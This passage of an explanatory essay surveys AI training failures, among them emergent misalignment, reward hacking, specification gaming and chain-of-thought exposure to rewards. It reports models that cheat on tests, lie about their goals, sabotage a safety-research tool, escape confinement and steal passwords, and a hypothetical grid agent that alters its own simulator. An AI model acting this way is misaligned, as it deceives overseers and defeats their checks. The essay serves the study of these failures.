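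The bug is also easy to test for. In the example above, the average reward should rise from 0.26 to about 0.75 during training. If the sign of r is reversed, the true average falls to about −2.5, and reading a dozen continuations would probably show that something was wrong.

The people who were worried answered that this had already happened at a leading AI company, and that more care in future might reduce the odds only tenfold. They also asked whether a system with reversed values might behave well until its developers released it. One person replied that a system needs time to learn to deceive, and would show its bad values before it could hide them. This argument would fail if the system acquired its abilities first and its goals afterwards, but the same person thought nobody was likely to build AI that way.

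That part of the reply is outdated, because developers now build language models in roughly that order, with text prediction first and rewards later. GPT-2 had already learned to write before its training on the reversed reward began. Still, reward training changes a model in many small steps, and the effects of the early steps would show in its output. An undetected sign error in a leading company's main model seems very unlikely today, though putting the chance at one in a million would require a lot of confidence in other people's testing.

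A mistake that raises a model's scores is much harder to catch, and the same OpenAI paper describes one. The team also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They told labelers to penalise inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying, and labelers in a hurry seem to have checked mainly whether a summary repeated the original. The model learned to copy, and 98% of the sentences in its news summaries came whole from the article. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time, so by the measure the team was watching, the training had succeeded. The researchers read the summaries themselves and thought the human ones were better. They admitted that they had failed to detect and penalise the copying during training.

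### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a much less predictable result. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time, by training the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for help with a Python program with an answer containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention.

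Afterwards, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), a press summary of the version that *Nature* published in January 2026. In reply to a philosophical question, the model wrote that AI should enslave humanity. In other answers, it gave harmful or violent advice. The team named the effect emergent misalignment.

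*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The effect did not appear when Betley's team trained on secure code. It also seems not to have appeared when they trained on conversations in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. So the security holes alone were not enough to cause the effect. It apparently depended on the assistant giving flawed code to a user who trusted it, without mentioning the flaws.

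OpenAI researchers soon reproduced and extended the result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Wrong advice in each field produced broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder for whoever checks the training data to notice, had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

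These experiments are only limited evidence about accidents, because the security holes were deliberate and a language model had written them. Wang and colleagues point out that all the earlier demonstrations used answers from a model instructed to be incorrect. They also found that visible misalignment required a lot of bad data. With 6,000 examples in total, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. A company would have to be very careless to get three quarters of its programming examples wrong, although Wang and colleagues warn that other research has corrupted models with much smaller shares of bad data.

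Text written by people has a weaker effect still. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary human writing, the models became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained models on human writing chosen for its connection to misalignment, mostly web pages about villains and domination. This did not reliably make the models broadly misaligned, but training on requests and answers that a model had generated from the same material did. This might be because a model wrote them, or because assistants learn how to behave from text in the form of requests and answers. Either way, the weaker effect of human writing helps explain why language models can learn from the vast amount of buggy human code on the internet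 without becoming malicious.

That reassurance may not last as models write more of their successors' training data. A model that makes subtle mistakes could supply the kind of examples that had this effect in the experiments, without anyone intending it.

### Why a narrow fault spreads

The loss for insecure code doesn't depend on what the model would say about bank robbery or the future of humanity, so the training can change those answers too. The model could reach the same loss by learning a narrow rule about Python, and it is unclear why it learns something broader instead.

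Wang and colleagues looked for the answer inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks up a model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable subject or tone. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the thousand that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad data and tested them one at a time by artificially raising or lowering their activity. Ten had an especially strong influence on misalignment. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Raising it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and lowering it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

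They suggest that GPT-2's successors learn to imitate all sorts of characters from the text they first train on, including nasty and sarcastic ones. Such characters are more likely to hand over insecure code, so training on that code reduces the loss by making them more prominent, which also brings out their other habits. A second experiment supports this. The team trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, with a grader that scored wrong answers highly. A score carries far less information than a written example, but the model still became broadly misaligned. Its chain of thought sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona, which suggests that the training drew on something already in the model.

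Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature in well-behaved models raised their rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. But these features may be only part of the explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages a model's ability to keep the characters it plays distinct. When the researchers asked models to play many different people, the one trained on insecure code showed less variety in its internal activity than the original model or one trained on secure code.

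The most useful result for prediction is that the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the usual tests still showed 0% misalignment. A developer who watched that feature might catch the problem early. Wang and colleagues add that they already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and that finding an unknown kind may be much harder.

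### Cheating that turned into sabotage

Developers have good reasons not to train a model on deliberately insecure code, but they often train models on programming tasks with automatic tests, and some of those tests can be passed without solving the task. For example, a program may report success and exit before the tests run. When a model learns such tricks, it is called reward hacking.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a November 2025 Anthropic study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and trained it on programming tasks that the company had used in real training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to do things nobody had trained it to do. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be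 aligned. When someone asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then answered with a reassuring lie. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

This is closer to an accident than the insecure-code experiments were, because leaving a loophole in a test is an ordinary mistake. But it isn't fully accidental, since the researchers knew about the loopholes and told the model where to look.

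Other groups have had mixed success in repeating the result. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom studied four models with public weights at the UK's AI Security Institute. The models regularly learned to cheat, but this did not consistently lead to other bad behavior. One small model, Olmo 7B, ended up willing to frame an innocent colleague in 65% of trials of one test, yet gave bad answers to only 2.5% of questions of the kind Betley's team had used. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, changed very little in the version of the experiment closest to Anthropic's hints. The researchers report that their most egregiously misaligned models came from a run in which a misconfiguration combined two versions of the experiment.

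Anthropic also found that telling the model during training that cheating was allowed made it much less misaligned in other ways, though it went on cheating. Strict warnings against cheating made the misalignment worse. The company calls giving this permission "inoculation prompting" and uses it in training Claude. The finding fits the result with educational code, because in both cases the model does the same thing but the context makes it innocent, so a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to disobey.

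Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, confirmed the remedy on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a program could pass only by cheating. After 24 short training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time and were more misaligned in general. Models given the inoculating instructions cheated just as much but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

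The researchers then tried a seemingly better version of the same idea. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents saying that reward hacking is harmless and helps developers find weaknesses. Every test they ran indicated that the model had accepted this. It defended the view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. On a scale where higher is worse, the runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the runs without them between 0.25 and 0.36. The researchers think the documents may have strengthened the association between cheating and bad behaviour that they were supposed to break.

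This result is the most discouraging of these for predicting what training will do. The researchers already knew about emergent misalignment, had a theory that had worked once, and checked that the first half of their treatment had taken effect, but the second half still backfired. This was one experiment on one fairly old model, and better-written documents might have worked. But a developer who relied on the model's stated beliefs would have expected the opposite of what happened.

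### How cheaply the damage can be undone

Emergent misalignment spreads easily, but it might also be easy to remove. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 insecure programs, this time on secure ones. About 120 examples, or 2% of the original number, were enough to lower its misalignment score to practically zero. A similar number of correct answers about health, a subject unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5%. Judging by these results alone, emergent misalignment would be a minor problem, because companies normally finish training a model with far more good data than this.

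Anthropic's study had already given a reason for doubt. The researchers tried to repair their cheating model with human feedback, the method Ziegler's team had pioneered on GPT-2. The model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that ordinary questions can fail to reveal a fault in a model. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 on the mixture. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions at most 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. But when the same questions came with an instruction to write the answer as a piece of Python text, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers far more often, 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and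 31.2% for GPT-4.1. In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Good data after the bad did not remove the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 helpful conversations, and the misalignment still came back when a question looked like a programming task. This doesn't flatly contradict the easy repair. Wang's team got the best results with secure code, which corrects the fault where the model learned it, and they suspected that good data from other areas mainly suppresses the wider symptoms. A developer who knows where the fault came from can therefore probably fix it easily, but one who doesn't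 may add thousands of good examples, see no problems in testing, and release a model that still has the fault.

The same paper also revises two of the more hopeful findings. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for educational purposes does become misaligned when a question contains wording like that of the training requests. Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness, since instructions that resemble the inoculating ones can set off the misalignment even when they mean the opposite. The effect was smaller but did not disappear when a model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method.

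In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested what might happen if a company let reward hacking go unchecked. They trained a model as large as the company's Opus models on 80 real training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its confinement, stole passwords and attacked outside companies to get hold of an answer key. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Unlike the cheating model of 2025, which came from roughly the same kind of deliberate mistake at the same company, this one showed no sign of sabotaging safety research, and it seemed aligned whenever there was no grader to satisfy.

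"Emergent Misalignment" reports that normal tests of behaviour made it very hard to tell that anything was wrong with the model. This weakens the reassurance people drew from the reversed sign, that a serious fault would be obvious. Anthropic has had the same difficulty with its released models. After they took part in security incidents in 2026, the company wrote that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment that severe.

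## Wrong objectives pursued well: the 2016 boat race and a 2026 theorem on catastrophe

Anthropic's reward-seeking model did what its training had rewarded, and so did a much simpler program that OpenAI trained ten years earlier to play a boat-racing game.

### A boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a boat with a high score would also be racing well.

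The agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It turned in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared, and never finished the race. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

This was a specification error, because points were treated as a measure of racing. The game counted the points correctly and the learning program increased them as designed, so there was no faulty line of code for an engineer to find and correct, as there was when OpenAI reversed a sign in 2019. Human players had presumably never exposed the error because they already wanted to win the race.

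DeepMind (2020) attributes the circling to rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards make learning easier, but they can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means the agent gains points for reaching a better position and loses the same number for going back, so a full circle earns nothing.

Clark and Amodei suggested letting the agent imitate human players, or having people judge its attempts. They thought very little feedback might have prevented the circling, which seems likely. But human feedback is also only a proxy for what people want, and in 2019 OpenAI's labelers rewarded GPT-2 for copying. Coding agents now do something similar to the boat when they edit the tests meant to check their work.

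Some mismatch of this kind is very hard to avoid. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward hackable if an agent can increase it by changing its behaviour in a way that lowers the reward its designers care about. The paper proves that if the agent may behave in any way, including partly at random, two genuinely different rewards are always hackable unless one of them is constant. But hacking can be harmless. The boat could not leave its game, so the worst it could do was race badly.

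### Two ways of knowing nothing

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked when a hackable reward leads to disaster. In their model, a designer has preferences over outcomes, where an outcome is everything that happens after the agent starts work. The true reward r\* scores each outcome by those preferences, from −1 to 1. The designer can't write r\* down exactly, so the agent receives an approximation, the proxy reward r̂. The agent then picks the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected proxy reward:

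π̂ = the policy π that maximises Σ P(o|π) × r̂(o)

P(o|π) is the probability that policy π leads to outcome o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The agent knows these probabilities, which makes it extremely capable. Its performance is the average true reward it earns.

To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare this performance with two baselines, each reflecting a kind of ignorance. The first is a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a neural network with random weights would probably fall over and lie there, useless but fairly harmless. They call the value of the best such policy the contemporary value, V₀, because it is roughly what the designer has before using any AI.

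The other is a very capable agent with a reward chosen without any information. If someone gave a superintelligent robot a random network as its reward, the robot would do everything in its power to produce whatever camera images happened to score highly, and the result might look nothing like the world people live in. The value of the best such reward is the primordial value, V̄, which the researchers expect to be close to zero and far below V₀. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V† between the two. A catastrophe in this sense needn't threaten humanity, and if the designer runs a power company, a long blackout could be enough.

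### How much the designer has to specify

A simple case shows the reasoning behind the theorem. Suppose that one outcome in a hundred is safe and that the agent can bring about one outcome in a thousand, but the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent can reach. It is as if the outcomes were sorted at random into 1,000 groups and the agent could reach only one group. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward, so the designer needs a safe outcome to have the highest proxy reward in as many groups as possible.

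If the proxy contains no information about the designer's preferences, the top outcome in a group is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely). The designer must therefore supply at least 2,330 bits in total.

The general theorem has the same form:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

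D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

I(r\*; r̂) is the number of bits about the true reward that the proxy contains. p is the chance that a capable agent would succeed if it tried to produce the most attainable outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between two weighted coins, and σ̄ measures how much the true reward varies when the agent maximises the best uninformed reward.

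The inequality holds for any proxy that keeps the agent's performance at or above V†, under two main conditions: the designer's preferences are statistically independent of what the agent can bring about, and the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. The designer must also choose the proxy knowing nothing about the environment beyond what the preferences reveal. Under these conditions, perfectly maximising a proxy with too few bits leads to catastrophe.

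How alarming this is depends on the numbers. With V† at 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.01, D is again 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer needs about 290 kilobytes of information, and if p is one in a billion, about 290 megabytes. Both amounts are far more than OpenAI's labelers supplied in 2019. Choosing the best of four continuations gives at most two bits, so 5,000 choices give at most 10,000 bits, although GPT-2 had also learned a good deal about human preferences from its training text. A large company today could easily supply 290 megabytes.

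### The agent that runs the grid

Marklund and colleagues think the real numbers are much more extreme. They imagine a power company using a coding agent to maintain its grid software. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. This increases its reward but also the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

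In this example, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. The researchers suggest that specifying one record might take terabytes. Any particular record is also very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan covering perhaps millions or billions of them.

These are rough guesses, and the first is less convincing than it looks. The theorem gives the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far smaller than the number needed to describe it. If one record in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough. Terabytes are necessary only if safe records are unimaginably rare. They may be that rare among all possible records, since most would be gibberish, but a designer can rule out a vast number of bad records with a single general instruction. The theorem's independence condition excludes this possibility, because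 it means that an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next.

The researchers acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem in which the designer can generalise somewhat. They sort the outcomes into known groups and assume that all outcomes in a group have the same true reward. The inequality stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching the most attainable group. They argue that p would remain tiny, but only by assuming that the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. This assumption seems wrong for the grid. No agent could reproduce a given year's logs to the last character, but a competent operator has a good chance of producing some year in which the lights stay on. For a group that broad, p is close to 1 and hardly increases the bound.

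They could reply that such a broad group would also contain disasters. For example, the lights might stay on because the agent has locked the engineers out. The outcomes in the group would then not be equally good, and the second theorem would not apply. How much a designer must specify therefore depends on whether there are broad, attainable descriptions of safety that exclude disasters, and neither theorem establishes whether there are.

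### Danger from competence

Under the theorem's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. An untrained agent at the power company might cause small problems, but it would need considerable skill even to write a change that the engineers accepted. In this model, an agent must be competent to cause a catastrophe, whereas a failing chip was enough to cause false missile alarms. But in their later paper, Marklund and colleagues note that in some environments even random actions could have very bad results.

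If competence is the problem, limiting it should help, and a third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, gives a condition under which it does. The agent now chooses its behaviour to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from harmless behaviour)

where harmless behaviour means picking at random among the best uninformed policies. With λ at zero, the agent stays harmless and useless. As λ grows, it approaches the perfect maximiser. The researchers prove that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some value of λ give a result better than V₀, provided that some of the harmless policies sometimes turn out better than others.

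This has the same form as the penalty that kept GPT-2 close to ordinary text, with λ equal to 1/β. The theorem guarantees that a useful proxy and a safe λ exist, but it does not provide a way to find them. The 2019 accident shows why a safe λ is not enough without a useful proxy, since a weaker pull towards the reversed reward would have made the model less obscene but still no better than the original. The researchers acknowledge that a company that set λ too low would also lose much of the benefit it wanted from the agent.

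### A revised definition of catastrophe

The same three researchers later replaced their lower baseline. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), they report that an early version of their other paper used the value of pursuing an unrelated goal as the baseline. They now call that definition problematic because it isn't obvious what an agent pursuing such a goal would achieve. The change doesn't affect the proof of the original theorem, but it makes it less clear that performance near V̄ should be called catastrophic.

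The new definition starts from the baseline value, which is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Falling below it is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. The researchers therefore add the orthogonal value, the value of a course of events that has no connection with what people want and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

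V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

They illustrate this with Minecraft, a computer game in which people build things out of blocks. After somebody has spent a long time building a city, the baseline is that the city keeps improving. An orthogonal course of events might fill every cell of the world with a random block. That would destroy the city, but it almost certainly wouldn't create anything the builder detests, such as houses shaped like giant spiders. An agent with exactly reversed values might build those. The definition therefore separates the ordinary worry about misaligned AI from the fear of a sign error that could be worse than extinction.

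Because V is an average, the definition can rate very different dangers as equally catastrophic. An agent with a 10% chance of wiping out everything people have built and a 90% chance of changing nothing is catastrophic to degree 0.1, and so is an agent certain to destroy a tenth of the value. The difference matters for existential risk because only the first agent might destroy everything.

### Patches, rules and imperfect maximisers

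An engineer at the power company could forbid the agent to touch the thresholds or the simulator. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a reward against a failure once they have identified it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

But the theorem assumes that the proxy never changes, so it doesn't cover patches made after the agent has started work. The researchers recommend something close to regular patching, in which the designer watches the agent and gives feedback, and the agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of. This can work only if people survive the first serious failure and notice it in time. OpenAI could watch its boat and start again as often as it liked. An agent that has altered the simulator has also disabled the test that would have shown the engineer that a patch was needed, and Wiener's warning about purposes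 matters most in such cases.

The theorem also covers only rewards for outcomes. A designer can instead reward the actions themselves, for example by training an agent to imitate people, which is how language models are first trained. Imitation alone is unlikely to produce a strategy nobody has thought of, which limits a model's usefulness as well as its danger. A company can't train a system to copy a cancer cure that doesn't exist, but it can reward the system for finding one. So the pressure to reward outcomes will probably grow.

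The theorem also assumes a nearly perfect maximiser. The researchers claim that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. But they acknowledge that companies usually stop training early and release a model with fixed weights, which isn't explicitly maximising anything. Some people worry that such a model might still behave as if it were, a question the researchers leave to future work.

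### Splitting errors into two parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how real models fail. They gave each model the same problem at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 if its errors are purely random.

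On coding tasks, they used automatic tests that each attempt either passes (scored 1) or fails (scored 0). For a single test, the formula gives these values:

| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

When a model passes nine times in ten, its errors are mostly random, but when it never passes, its error is completely systematic, even if it has the right objective and only lacks the ability to achieve it.

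The researchers did the work in the summer of 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights. All are now well behind the best models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about an AI's attitudes, such as whether it wants to survive.

The clearest result is that models' errors were more random on questions where they reasoned for longer and on software tasks where they took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since harder problems take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same problem. Longer attempts succeeded about as often as shorter ones, but their errors were clearly more random. Telling models to think for longer, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced the random share of errors for every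 model except Sonnet 4.

Model size made less of a difference. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more systematic on easy questions and, if anything, more random on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

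In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI consistently pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

### Too much from too little

The blogger RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. He also argued that an error caused by inability is not evidence about a model's goals, though the measure can count errors from either inability or wrong goals as bias. The first row of the table supports this point. He added that a dangerous system could make very few errors, nearly all random, and still pursue its own ends competently. Commenters on *The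 hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the 2023 post behind the study, had already complained that a thermostat counts as very coherent under the post's notion of coherence.

Replying under RobertM's post, the researchers conceded that they had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence and that "coherence" was a confusing word, and they revised the blog post. They defended their claim about size by noting that two of three kinds of evidence showed errors becoming more random as intelligence increased. But one of those two is a survey of people's opinions about which animals, organisations and machines are coherent, and the other is the small imitation task. Only the third comes from full language models, and its results are mixed.

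The finding about length is stronger, though it also has critics. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the questions may explain it. A short argument might support only one answer, while longer arguments could support several, whichever model was answering. This would be enough to produce the result, and the study doesn't rule it out. A commenter on RobertM's post thought the result obvious, since harder tasks lead to more mistakes. That can't fully explain the result on the coding tasks, because the measure used there treats errors on a test as more systematic when fewer attempts pass it.

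### Which errors matter most

The study conflicts less with the theorem than it first appears to. The researchers believe that the objectives in their tasks were well specified. They split bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the designers intended. They expect variance and the first kind of bias to shrink towards zero as models become more capable, so the second kind would dominate if the objective were badly chosen.

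Suppose the model's own departure is 0.3, the objective's is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3. The error is 0.4² + 0.3 = 0.46, and 65% of it is random. If a better model has a departure of 0.01 and a variance of 0.005, with the same objective, the error falls to about 0.017, and only 29% is random. The better model makes far fewer mistakes, but most of its remaining error comes from the designers' mistake in setting the objective. OpenAI's boat, for example, scored more points than people did but kept making the same error when judged by the race.

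A small systematic error can also outweigh a much larger random error over many actions. Suppose that each action has a random error of typical size 1 and a constant error of 0.001 in one direction. After n independent actions, the random errors add up to about √n, because they partly cancel, and the constant errors add up to 0.001n. The totals are equal after a million actions, and after 100 million the systematic total is ten times larger. Similarly, when Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change.

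Not all harm adds up like this, and one random error at a nuclear power station could be worse than many small biases. But a random error doesn't usually recur at the next power station, or continue after the operators step in. An agent that consistently pursues the wrong objective might do both, so systematic errors seem more likely to threaten humanity as a whole.

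## Bugs that exposed Claude models' reasoning to the training reward

Developers can catch systematic faults in a model by reading what it writes while it works. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a bug might have made this check less reliable for several of its Claude models. The bug caused no visible failure, and the models still did their tasks well.

### Why developers keep reasoning out of the reward

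Recent language models usually write a chain of thought before they answer or act. People and monitoring programs read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to fake a test result, because it may reveal cheating that isn't visible in the finished work.

This works less well if training also scores the reasoning. Suppose a grader gives no points whenever a model's reasoning mentions cheating. The model can then earn points either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and training encourages both. The table uses invented numbers and the formula from the GPT-2 experiment, which multiplies the share of each behaviour by e^(r/β) and rescales. Every outcome earns a reward r of 1, except a cheat that the reasoning mentions, which earns 0.

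| Behaviour | Before training | After mild pressure (β = 0.5) | After strong pressure (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 80% | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| Cheats, and the reasoning mentions it | 18% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Cheats, and the reasoning doesn't mention it | 2% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The method is tempting because it does make cheating rarer. But the model would still cheat about 2.6% of the time, and nearly all of that cheating would be invisible in its reasoning, so someone who relied on the reasoning would think cheating had almost disappeared. If the grader saw only the answers and couldn't detect the cheats, all three behaviours would earn the same reward and their shares wouldn't change. The model would still cheat 20% of the time, but inspectors would see most of it and could fix the cause.

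Even without this problem, the chain of thought is an imperfect safeguard. Anthropic says in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that it has "little confidence" that any leading model's reasoning gives a complete picture of how it reached its answer. It claims only that a model generally has to write down its steps when it needs many of them to work something out. A complicated harmful plan should therefore leave traces in the text, though a simple one might not.

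In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a clarifying paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the document that describes the model and its safety tests). In it, Anthropic said it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought, which is the model's reasoning.

### Two errors in one model

In February, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported a small breach of this practice. A "technical error" had let the reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (scored attempts at a task). Most of these episodes came late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a subject related to misuse.

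Anthropic disclosed a much larger error on 7 April, in the update on Mythos Preview. In some training environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises its tasks), the code that computed the reward had access to the chain of thought. The affected episodes, about 8% of Mythos Preview's total, involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of scientific and technical tasks. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though not necessarily to the same extent.

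So Opus 4.6 had both errors, and in February Anthropic had reported only the smaller one. It disclosed the larger one at least two months after releasing Opus 4.6, and the error had also been present for an unknown period during training. In describing the larger error, Anthropic did not explain how or when its staff found it, and it removed some text from that part of the public version to protect its intellectual property.

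The error also affected 7.8% of episodes for the later Opus 4.7 and a much smaller share for Opus 4.8, according to readers' comments on Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought). The drop suggests that Anthropic had fixed most of the problem by the time it trained Opus 4.8, which it released in late May.

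### Redwood's criticism

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, counts the two errors as independent accidents. It also points to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning was exposed to the training reward, apparently because Anthropic wasn't clear about whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood argues that after the smaller error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its procedures so that nothing similar could happen again.

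This is a little unfair in the case of Opus 4.6, since both errors occurred while training that model. It's unclear whether Anthropic could have avoided the problem in Mythos Preview, because we don't know how much of its training remained when the company found the smaller error. But it looks bad that finding the smaller error apparently didn't lead anyone to the larger one.

The large error should have been easy to find. Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of them contained reasoning that shouldn't have been there, the chance of seeing at least one would be

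1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 99.98%

Reading even 36 examples would give a 95% chance of finding the larger error. The smaller error produced one bad episode in 10,000, so reading 100 examples would give only a 1% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 examples. Redwood also notes that the inspector would have to know that the goal was to keep the reasoning out of the training reward.

A program could check many more episodes. It would change the reasoning in a finished episode, leave everything else the same, and compute the reward again. If the reward changed by more than its usual random variation, the code must have been using the reasoning. Redwood estimates that noticing the error in the 4.6 models should have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable process to prevent it should have taken a couple of weeks.

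These are estimates by outsiders, and Redwood describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as wild speculation. It guesses that many teams were building environments in parallel, and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. Anthropic reviewed its environments before training, but says it was looking for reward hacks and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. One commenter wrote that software engineers already solve such problems with automatic tests that run before a serious release, and suspected that the engineers and the safety staff hadn't been talking to each other. Another asked whether a change written by Claude had caused the error. That is a fair question, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but the discussion did not settle it.

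Anthropic had published a similar assessment before Redwood's post. It had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that they "reflect a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with Mythos Preview, and rated the overall risk from the model's misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", chiefly because the model was more capable and worked with less supervision.

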